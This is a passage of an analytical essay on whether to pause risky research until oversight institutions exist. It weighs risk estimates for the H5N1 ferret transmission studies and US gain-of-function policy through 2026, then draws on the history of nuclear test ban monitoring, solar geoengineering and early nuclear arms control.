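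Multiplying the reductions together also assumes that the protective measures fail independently, but some would fail together. A worker who does not notice a torn glove will neither take the drugs nor enter quarantine. Fouchier counted these two measures as a 500-fold reduction. If staff failed to notice one exposure in ten, the combined reduction would be only about tenfold, because the unnoticed exposures would get no protection from either measure. One in ten is an invented figure, but Fouchier's calculation does not allow for any unnoticed exposures. A few shared failures like this would be enough to raise his estimate by several orders of magnitude.

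Infected laboratory workers nonetheless rarely infect other people. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that American laboratories recorded 639 releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of them led to infections, and none of the infected workers died or infected anyone else. Fouchier could also cite a decade of flu transmission studies without a recorded infection. But few of the microbes in the American records spread from person to person as easily as flu, so those records are weak evidence of what would happen if a worker caught a strain that spreads easily.

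Fouchier also compared the risk with that of natural flu pandemics, which have occurred about every 30 years, or with roughly a 3% chance per year. At the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, 28 laboratories would together add about another 3% per year. Whether the work is dangerous therefore depends partly on how many laboratories do it, which one team's estimate of its own safety doesn't take into account.

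### What the commissioned assessment settled

During the pause, NIH hired a company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits independently. Gryphon delivered its report between 2015 and 2016. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarises the report's main estimate as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American research of this kind would start a global pandemic. Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents.

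These figures are far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's. Gryphon's range for the whole country overlaps with theirs for a single laboratory, so it implies less danger per laboratory, but even its lowest figure is one pandemic in 50,000 years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubled Gryphon's range to include misuse, then quadrupled it on the assumption that a quarter of the work takes place in the United States. The resulting worldwide risk, 0.016% to 0.8% per year, is the range to use for d.

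The high end of Gryphon's range is still 50 times the low end. Someone who trusts the high end would probably want the work stopped, while someone who trusts the low end might accept it for a moderate benefit. Two of the company's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande, later called for basic research into laboratory safety in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017). The government had commissioned a calculation, but better data on accidents would have required experiments and years of record-keeping. And no assessment could determine how many expected deaths the government should accept in exchange for knowledge about flu.

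### Whether safer research would do

Defenders of the ferret experiments said that the results would help choose which wild viruses to worry about and which vaccines to prepare. They also pointed out that only an experiment could prove that H5N1 can become transmissible between mammals. If the research improves surveillance, stopping the research also leads to deaths, which an estimate of d cannot include.

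Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the alternative to these experiments was other flu research. A funder who turns them down can spend the money on safer virology, better surveillance or a vaccine that works against many strains. Any of these might also lead to unforeseen discoveries, so the chance of one is not a reason to choose the dangerous option. Lipsitch and Galvani made the point in ethical terms. They read the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 principles for experiments on people, as allowing research that endangers life only when the benefits are large enough and safer methods could not provide them.

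The critics also doubted the practical benefits. The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a list of warning signs from one strain may mislead about another. One mutation on such lists turned up in some samples of the 2009 pandemic flu without making them more harmful or more contagious. Lipsitch added in Scientific American in 2015 that no prediction method had ever identified a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic. Some governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the ferret experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no change in their preparations afterwards.

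This is a good argument against the specific claims made for surveillance in 2014. It is weaker as a general rule, because prediction methods may improve and the experiments might help improve them. But the critics showed that d should be weighed only against the extra benefit over the next-best research, which is usually much smaller than the benefit of studying flu at all.

### From the pause to case-by-case review

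The White House issued guidance for a new system, Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), in January 2017, and NIH lifted the funding pause that December, after a little over three years. P3CO applied the release condition to each project separately. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services had to review any proposal likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen and consider, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question.

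The panel reviewed only the proposals that the funding agency sent to it, no more than a handful over the years. Perhaps few scientists proposed such work, or perhaps the agency defined it so narrowly that most projects never reached the panel. Critics believed the second explanation. Outsiders could not easily tell which was right, because they would have needed to examine the proposals that the agency had decided not to refer.

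In May 2024 the government published a broader policy that covered both pandemic pathogens and other research open to misuse. It asked scientists and their universities to identify risky work first, and a federal department would review only the most dangerous category. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, a journal editorial, had already concluded that scientists never resolved the controversy over the ferret experiments and that COVID-19 had reopened it.

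### The 2025 suspension and the 2026 ban

The executive order suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the White House completed a new policy, which was due within 120 days. The policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspension in force until the funding agencies have issued guidance and set up a single review body. When the first condition for lifting the suspension was met, the government had in effect replaced it with a second.

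The policy prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or runs a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes. These include making a microbe more transmissible, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct one. The ferret experiments would almost certainly fall under this ban. A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can go ahead if the review body finds that it does not belong in the first. Scientists must submit a plan to reduce the risks, but the policy does not let them use the plan to do prohibited work safely. A laboratory therefore could not get federal funding for the ferret experiments even if it could prove Fouchier's figures.

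Sequencing arguments therefore no longer apply to the prohibited experiments, because no institution or safety record would make them permissible. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, even if it designs new microbes. For now, so is privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money.

| Measure | Release condition | Who judges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, January 2012 | 60 days; later, rules in each country | The researchers | Ended after about a year |
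| US funding pause, October 2014 | A new government policy | The US government | Ended December 2017 |
| P3CO, 2017 | Approval of each project | Health department panel, for projects that funders referred | A handful of reviews |
| Suspension, May 2025 | A new policy; later, guidance and a review body as well | The White House and funding agencies | Still in force when the policy appeared in July 2026 |
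| Ban, July 2026 | None for prohibited work; a finding that other work is not prohibited | Review body recommends, funding agency decides | Replaced P3CO and the 2024 policy |

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the flagged projects stay paused until both parts of the new condition are met. The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November. Universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees, and cannot submit a potentially dangerous project without one. Researchers can do nothing to meet the government's part of the condition. If an agency is late with its guidance, the work stays stopped, and the agency suffers little from the delay.

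The suspension also covered work that few people considered a pandemic threat. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, the suspension halted 40 projects in 2025. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the others studied antibodies and had no direct connection to live pathogens. The 2014 pause drew similar complaints, and NIH exempted several of the original projects, but that pause named three viruses, while the 2026 policy applies to any microbe that can harm a person, animal or plant.

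*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's ASPR, presents the policy as one clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The feature on 虎嗅网 quotes Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for over a decade, as saying that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research altogether. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) would rather reduce the danger directly. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

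A vague definition also makes d harder to estimate. The 2014 and 2015 calculations covered one virus, one property and one kind of laboratory. Nobody could make a similar calculation for "research that might make any microbe more harmful", because that category includes both the ferret experiments and routine work on tuberculosis, and an average would not accurately describe the risk of either.

### How precisely one needs to know d

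A halt passes the ratio test if it lowers d/q, whatever the size of d. In 2014 the institution was a review system, which officials could design without more ferret experiments. A halt therefore passed the test on either side's figures, as long as it did not merely move the work to other countries.

The size of d does determine whether the improvement is worth the delay. If Lipsitch and Inglesby were right, a year of this work in one laboratory had an expected death toll of at least 1,700, which would justify a long delay. With Fouchier's probability, and even with the worst death toll of 1.6 billion, the expected toll is about one death every 20 years, which almost any useful finding would outweigh.

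Someone who finds Fouchier more convincing should still not use his number as it stands. If she is 99% sure that he is right and gives a 1% chance to the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, her own estimate is about 17 deaths per laboratory-year. That is some 350 times his estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that he has made a mistake. She would need to put that chance below about one in 35,000 before his figure contributed more to her estimate than the possibility that he is wrong. This reasoning can be abused, since anyone can invent a frightening number and ask for a 1% chance that it is true. Giving that 1% to Lipsitch and Inglesby's low figure is more reasonable because the figure starts from actual infections.

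Accident records alone could never confirm an estimate as low as Fouchier's. Under the rule his critics used, showing that a laboratory has less than one infection in a million years would take about 3 million laboratory-years without one. But researchers can measure some of the steps in the calculation. Regular blood tests would show how many infections staff fail to notice, and drills with a harmless microbe would show how often gloves leak and whether staff report the leaks. None of the three pauses required such measurements before work resumed, although the results would have narrowed the dispute whichever side they favoured.

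## Finding out whether the institution needs the research: the nuclear test ban

The usual reply to sequencing arguments is that stopping the research also lowers q, the yearly chance that the institution forms. The nuclear test ban is the strongest historical evidence for this reply. In 1958 nobody could reliably tell a small underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so governments could not have enforced a ban on such tests. Over the next four decades, seismologists learned to tell them apart. In 1996 governments signed a treaty that bans all nuclear explosions, though it has still not entered into force.

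*Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how, from 1946, the United States insisted on a working control system before any political agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first. American officials feared secret tests in a closed society, and Soviet officials expected foreign inspectors to spy. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out the controls. He called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow the talks. The Americans meant to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

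### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A nuclear test in the open air leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. A test deep underground traps the debris, so the only signals that reach distant countries are seismic waves. The fastest is the P-wave, which squeezes and stretches rock much as sound does air. Seismologists express a signal's strength as a magnitude, and each whole step up the scale means a wave ten times larger. A one-kiloton explosion (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) has a magnitude of roughly 4, as do thousands of earthquakes every year.

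A monitor has to notice the signal, match it with signals at other stations, locate its source, and then decide what caused it. Even the matching is difficult. The first fully contained underground test was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in September 1957. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, announced that no station more than 250 miles (about 400 km) away had detected it. After scientists protested, the commission raised the distance to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan instrument recorded many signals of about the same size that day, so someone who did not already know when the bomb had gone off could not have picked out the right one.

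In 1958, seismologists relied only on the direction of the ground's first movement to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. The method is sound in principle, but when the signal is weak, background noise often hides the first movement.

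### The Geneva system

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 for the Conference of Experts. Their only data on underground nuclear explosions came from the Rainier test. The Western delegates estimated that existing stations could identify 90% of explosions of 20 kilotons or more, but only 5% of those of one kiloton or more. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% at one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations.

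William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, 20 a year by the Soviet estimate or 100 by the American one. The experts recommended the Geneva system, a network based on his plan, after seven weeks of technical talks that achieved more than twelve years of diplomacy had. Diplomats began to negotiate a treaty on 31 October, and the three nuclear powers suspended their tests that autumn.

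### New data and the big hole

Shortly before the suspension, the United States had set off more underground explosions in Nevada, the Hardtack II series. In January 1959 its negotiators told the Soviet side that the new data had weakened the experts' conclusions. Earthquakes as strong as an explosion of a given size seemed to be ten to fifteen times more common than the experts had thought, and the Geneva system would identify 90% of events only at about 20 kilotons or above. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions. Only two of the Hardtack explosions had given enough data for such estimates. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number of such earthquakes was close to zero.

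Soon afterwards Albert Latter and other physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a theory of how to hide a test. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it, which sends out strong waves. If the bomb hangs in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to crush them, and the rock springs back. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 300-kiloton explosion look like a one-kiloton explosion. Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a test ban, had suggested the work. But Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a ban, thought the theory was correct and helped present it to the Soviet scientists, who asked why a country that wanted an agreement would pay people to find ways of breaking it.

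Experts from both sides met again in Geneva in November and December 1959 to examine the Hardtack data. They could not even agree on how an explosion's magnitude M depended on its yield Y in kilotons:

American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the two formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, this gap of about half a unit led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year a monitor would have to tell apart from a one-kiloton test. The Americans estimated 25,000 and the Soviet scientists 3,000. Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality in every dispute, although the American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a ban.

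Later formulas that Richards and Zavales quote give a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92 in Nevada, about halfway between the two earlier figures, and 4.45 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The cooler rock beneath Kazakhstan absorbs less of the seismic waves, so Soviet tests were easier to detect than even the Soviet scientists had said. Nobody could have known this in 1959, since the Soviet Union had not yet tested underground.

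### Vela Uniform

The White House had meanwhile asked the Panel on Seismic Improvement, chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner, how to improve the Geneva system. The panel reported in January 1959 that governments could put 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, lower instruments into deep holes away from surface noise, and fill the gaps between posts with automatic stations 170 km apart. It also suggested looking at surface waves, which travel along the ground more slowly than P-waves travel through the Earth. The panel thought that governments had neglected seismology and that more research was certain to improve detection.

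In its final report in March, the panel proposed spending about $18 million a year on better instruments and research, plus $12 million a year for two years on test explosions. American seismologists had been getting about $0.7 million a year. The Defense Department began the programme in September 1959 and named it Vela; the part on underground tests was Vela Uniform. By 1970 the government had spent $202 million on the seismology, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, whose records also helped geologists work out how the continents move.

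Some early results encouraged supporters of a treaty. Seismologists had estimated from records of 1932 and 1936 that the Soviet Union had 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, and better data lowered the estimate to about 40. Instruments in deep holes proved five to ten times more sensitive. Other results were discouraging. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton bomb 350 metres down in New Mexican salt. The signals were stronger than expected, but seismologists who analysed them put the source about 130 km deep, where only an earthquake could have occurred. Under the inspection rules the Soviet Union had proposed, nobody would have had the right to visit the site.

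Without a better way to identify seismic events, a more sensitive network would also have left monitors with more suspicious ones to explain. In March 1962 British and American experts estimated that Western stations could detect about 125 shallow events a year in the Soviet Union and that the Geneva system would detect about 1,000, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962).

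The surface waves mentioned in the panel's report provided a way to tell explosions from earthquakes. For a P-wave of the same size, a shallow earthquake produces stronger surface waves than an explosion does. In 1963 seismologists at Columbia University compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion of similar strength. By the late 1960s monitors could use this method to do what the United States had wanted in 1963, but the negotiators had already given up on banning underground tests.

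### The treaty of 1963

The negotiators had argued for three years about how many suspicious events inspectors could visit. In 1960 the United States wanted about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union later offered three. The American figure fell as the Vela results came in. By early 1963, with both governments shaken by the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering two or three.

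Research had therefore closed most of the gap, but only the American side had moved. The Soviet government regarded the number of inspections as a political matter, and no finding about earthquakes would have changed its concern about spying. It was also doubtful that the Senate would have approved a full ban even if the two leaders had agreed on a number. Trust was low, partly because the Soviet Union had ended the suspension of testing in September 1961 with a huge series of tests that it had clearly been preparing while the suspension was in force.

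In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty has no verification provisions because each country could detect the banned tests from outside the others' territory. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. Kennedy had won the US military's support for the treaty by promising to continue an extensive programme of underground testing.

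The network the experts recommended in 1958 was never built. Richards and Zavales estimate that it would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3, roughly ten times better than the United States was asking for in 1963. If they are right, the experts had designed a good enough institution, and the research that followed at first made governments less confident in it. But this is clear only because of later research, and in 1959 a careful adviser had good reason to doubt a design based on data from one explosion.

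### The threshold treaty and the missing data

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Any seismic station in the world can pick up an explosion of that size, so the dispute was now about how accurately outsiders could measure it. The Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990, although both countries said they were keeping to the limit.

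American monitors estimated Soviet yields with a formula based largely on Nevada, where hot rock weakens seismic waves, so explosions elsewhere looked larger than they were. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. The monitors later added a correction for the Soviet sites, but it was only about half as large as the data suggested. As a result, from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*).

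Officials also described the remaining uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. That was true of a single method. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the factor for their combined estimate is:

F = K^(1/√Z)

With K = 2, combining two methods gives a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. Seismologists could also measure other waves, especially from stations inside the Soviet Union, but the government did not formally combine the measurements.

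The simplest way to make the measurements more certain was to compare the signals from a few Soviet tests with their true yields. Under the treaty, each side would hand over the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct test area on ratification. In this case the research needed the institution, and when senators hesitated to ratify because the measurements were uncertain, they helped to keep better data out of reach.

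Some of the delay was deliberate. President Reagan's government rejected seismic methods and demanded that both sides use CORRTEX, which measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a hole next to the bomb. Inspectors can use it only at a test they know about in advance, so it would be useless for enforcing a complete ban. A former Defense Department official wrote after leaving office that opponents of a ban regarded these limitations as "virtues", because work on CORRTEX used up time. Paine worked for an organisation that campaigned for a test ban, so his account is partisan, but the official had served in the government he was describing.

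### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Paine's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), is an American environmental group with no authority to negotiate anything, but on 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the purpose as showing that verification was not an obstacle to a ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986), American scientists had placed about a dozen instruments in the hills of Kazakhstan by mid-July, creating the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site.

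The technology had already been available. In 1979 the US government itself had proposed an American station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviet government accepted a few months later, but by then the United States had restricted technology exports because of the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it withdrew the offer. By 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and had halted Soviet tests. The scientists then installed the instruments in less than two months.

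The two governments then carried out the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. Each exploded a nuclear bomb at its own test site while scientists from the other country measured the yield. An American quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* said they had "never seen Soviet yields before". At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have broken the treaty. The distant Soviet seismic stations that American officials had called unreliable gave 140, the planned yield. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with bringing about ratification on 11 December 1990.

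This is the best evidence that an institution may need some of the activity it is meant to restrain. But it needed very little, since only two of the about 500 underground tests the two countries carried out between 1976, when the limit took effect, and 1990 were for this purpose. Scientists also learned from recordings of ordinary weapons tests, and Richards and Zavales think monitoring those tests produced the greatest improvements. Chemical explosions could have supplied part of the same knowledge. American and Soviet scientists set off three large ones near the Kazakh site in 1987 to check the new stations.

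### The 1996 treaty and its network

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025) traces the group's work through reports and trials of a worldwide network to the system that the 1996 treaty adopted. The group kept working even when governments were not seriously negotiating a ban. Formal negotiations began in January 1994, and the treaty was ready for signature in September 1996. The diplomats could move that fast partly because they did not have to design a network first.

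The planned monitoring system has 337 facilities, of which 307 were certified by February 2026, according to the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026). The planned facilities include 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts proposed in 1958. Others detect sound in the air and the oceans or sample the air for radioactive material.

| Network | Stations | Smallest explosion it could reliably identify |
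|---|---|---|
| Existing stations, 1958 estimate | Those already in use | 20 kilotons |
| American calculation, 1958 | About 650 | 1 kiloton |
| Geneva system, 1958 estimate | 160–170 posts | 5 kilotons |
| Geneva system, January 1959 estimate | 160–170 posts | About 20 kilotons |
| Worldwide standard network, late 1960s | About 125 | Magnitude 4.5, or about 5 kilotons in Nevada and 1.2 in Kazakhstan |
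| Treaty's monitoring system, 2026 | 307 facilities of all types | About 0.5 kilotons |

These figures assume that nobody muffles the explosion. Decoupling works, but less well than Latter calculated. According to a US National Academies review cited in Liang (2026), *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the largest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in salt, and the factor in hard rock is probably 20 to 40. Decoupling is also hard to do. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tonnes, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting to dig the cavity, even though it did not need to be secret.

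In February 2026 the United States accused China of hiding a test in this way on 22 June 2020. The monitoring system had recorded two events that day, both far too weak to identify. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found that one of the signals could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The uncertainty is real, because a 400-tonne test muffled in rock would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. But a test that small would teach a weapons designer much less than a large one.

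The treaty allows inspectors to be sent in such cases, but only once it is in force, which requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list. Nine have not ratified it, including China, the United States, and Russia. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. As with the threshold treaty, a doubt that the institution could resolve helps governments justify keeping it from starting work. CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) reports 179 ratifications as of July 2026, but Tonga's did not bring the treaty any closer to taking effect.

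Before governments signed the treaty, there was about one test a week. Since then only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, so it would be wrong to call the treaty a failure on these grounds. But the restraint depends more on politics than on monitoring. The United States and Russia threatened to resume testing in late 2025, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), even though monitoring was better than ever. Contacts between experts depend on politics too. In 1963 the one seismologist in the American delegation asked to meet his Soviet colleagues and was told they were all unavailable. In July 2026 AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026) reported that an American expert on test detection had spent nearly two years in Chinese detention and faced trial for spying.

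### Pressure to use the results: solar geoengineering

Critics of some research fear that it will create pressure to use the results before anyone can control them. That fear is the main issue in the dispute over solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In *Science* in 2013, Edward Parson and David Keith argued that the lack of rules was holding up research and the lack of research was holding up rules. They proposed that governments rule out large interventions for now and allow experiments too small to affect the climate, which would also give officials practice at oversight.

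In 2022 Frank Biermann and other scholars called instead for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments would agree not to fund the technology, permit outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy it. The scholars doubted that the world could ever govern it fairly, and worried that the prospect of it would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

By then opponents had stopped SCoPEx, an experiment planned by Keith's colleagues at Harvard. The team wanted to release at most a couple of kilograms of particles from a balloon and study how they behaved. In 2021 it planned to test the equipment on a flight in northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the flight did not take place. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

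Critics objected that the research would raise d later, by making deployment easier and more respectable. Nobody seriously thought the balloon itself was dangerous. The critics may be right, but there have been so few outdoor experiments that there is hardly any evidence either way. Parson and Keith's hope that small experiments would lead to rules has not really been tested either.

### q with and without the research

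Research on the test ban supplied ways of checking and, when governments allowed it, contacts between experts. It could not make governments want a treaty. As a rough model, let w be the chance in any year that the governments are willing to agree, and m the chance that they then have a way of checking that they all accept. If the two are independent:

q = w × m

Suppose w is 10%. If seismologists raise m from 10% to 80%, q rises from 1% to 8%. But if w is zero, q stays at zero however good the seismometers are. The Cuban missile crisis raised w in 1963 while m for underground tests was still low, and governments signed the treaty they could already verify. In the 1990s w rose again, m was high, and they signed the full ban. Opportunities like these are rare and brief, which is a reason to do the research before one comes. However, w and m are not fully independent, because a government that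 does not want a treaty can reject good evidence, as the Reagan administration did.

The model also shows why it matters which research stops. In the table below, "disaster" means any harm that continued weapons testing might cause, and the numbers are invented.

| What people halt | Yearly danger, d | Yearly chance of protection, q | Chance that disaster comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 8% | 11% |
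| Seismology | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Weapons tests, except a few to calibrate instruments | 0.2% | 6% | 3% |

Halting most weapons tests passes the ratio test, even if monitors lose some useful recordings, but halting the seismology fails it badly because earthquake research endangers nobody. So the test ban supports the reply to sequencing arguments only for the part of the research that the institution needs. Someone who uses the reply should be able to say what that part is. Berkner's panel did this in January 1959, when it named the instruments, the spacing of the stations and the waves to study. Within a decade, seismologists had shown that the surface waves worked.

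## Checking who goes ahead if you wait: nuclear and biological weapons

A country, company or laboratory that stops its own research removes only its own share of d, the yearly chance of disaster. Its rivals may carry on as before, stop as well, or speed up to take the lead. Let a be the yearly danger from one's own work, b the danger from everyone else's work if one goes ahead, and b′ the danger from their work if one waits. Then:

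d = a + b, if one goes ahead

d = b′, if one waits

Waiting lowers the danger by a + (b − b′). If going ahead draws others in, b is larger than b′, and a pause removes more than your own share of the danger. If a pause encourages rivals to race for the lead, b′ is larger than b, and the pause may even increase the danger. The numbers below are invented and assume that the yearly chance of protection, q, stays at 5%.

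| Choice and response | Own danger | Rivals' danger | Total, d | Chance that disaster comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 17% |
| Wait, and rivals carry on | 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 11% |
| Wait, and most rivals stop too | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Wait, and rivals race for the lead | 0 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 18% |

Everything therefore depends on how rivals respond, and the history of nuclear and biological weapons has some of the best-documented examples.

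### Inspection first or prohibition first

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about half a dozen according to Goldschmidt, a former official of the French Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union had none but kept a much larger army. Both governments said they wanted to rid the world of the bomb, and a United Nations commission of 12 countries met to work out how.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented its plan on 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would wait until this system was in "effective operation" before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite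 order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then set up a system of supervision, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

Gromyko's sequence, disarming before inspection, would have left the United States exposed. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime research, pointed out that the country had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, according to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress. Giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union with the stronger forces. The Americans would also have destroyed their weapons before any inspector could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Stalin had in fact launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945.

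The order of steps in the Baruch Plan left the Soviet Union exposed. The first stage was a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, so Soviet officials would have had to reveal where their deposits were while the Americans kept their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have left partway through and lost little by leaving. The Soviet Union could not have taken back what it had revealed. Foreign inspectors would also have seen how badly the war had damaged the country, which its leaders were anxious to hide.

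The Soviet position shifted in November 1946, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies, according to documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But Soviet negotiators would accept only periodic visits to declared sites and had little to say about finding secret ones. In December the commission voted ten to none for a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. The talks dragged on until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test. In 1952 the Soviet Union proposed that prohibition and control take effect at the same time, which would have settled the question of order, but it still would not let inspectors interfere in a country's internal affairs.

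If the United States had stopped making bombs in 1946, the Soviet programme would probably have continued. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes was enough to make the talks fail. In the terms used above, b′ was about as large as b. But the United States had already raised b by bombing Japan in 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the bombing sped up the Soviet project and led Britain to restart its own. It also showed every physicist that a bomb would work, which no later pause could undo.

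American officials disagreed about how long their lead would last. Bush and the chemist James Conant expected a Soviet bomb in three to four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected it to take 20 years, a figure Conant called "highly unsafe". The Soviet Union took four years. Someone who expects a 20-year lead has little reason to make concessions for an agreement, so Groves's estimate was dangerous to act on.

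### Missiles with several warheads

In the 1960s American engineers found a way to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) make a first strike more tempting. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. Destroying all the silos would take 2,000 single-warhead missiles, twice as many as the attacker has, but only 250 missiles with eight warheads each.

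*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces the American decision to develop MIRVs. President Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965, mainly so that American missiles could overwhelm any Soviet missile defences. The State Department and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared that the Soviet Union would have to develop MIRVs too. State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new weapons in January 1967, but the military wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to check it. The first American flight test took place on 16 August 1968. Talks on limiting nuclear missiles were due to begin that autumn, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia a few days after the test prevented them.

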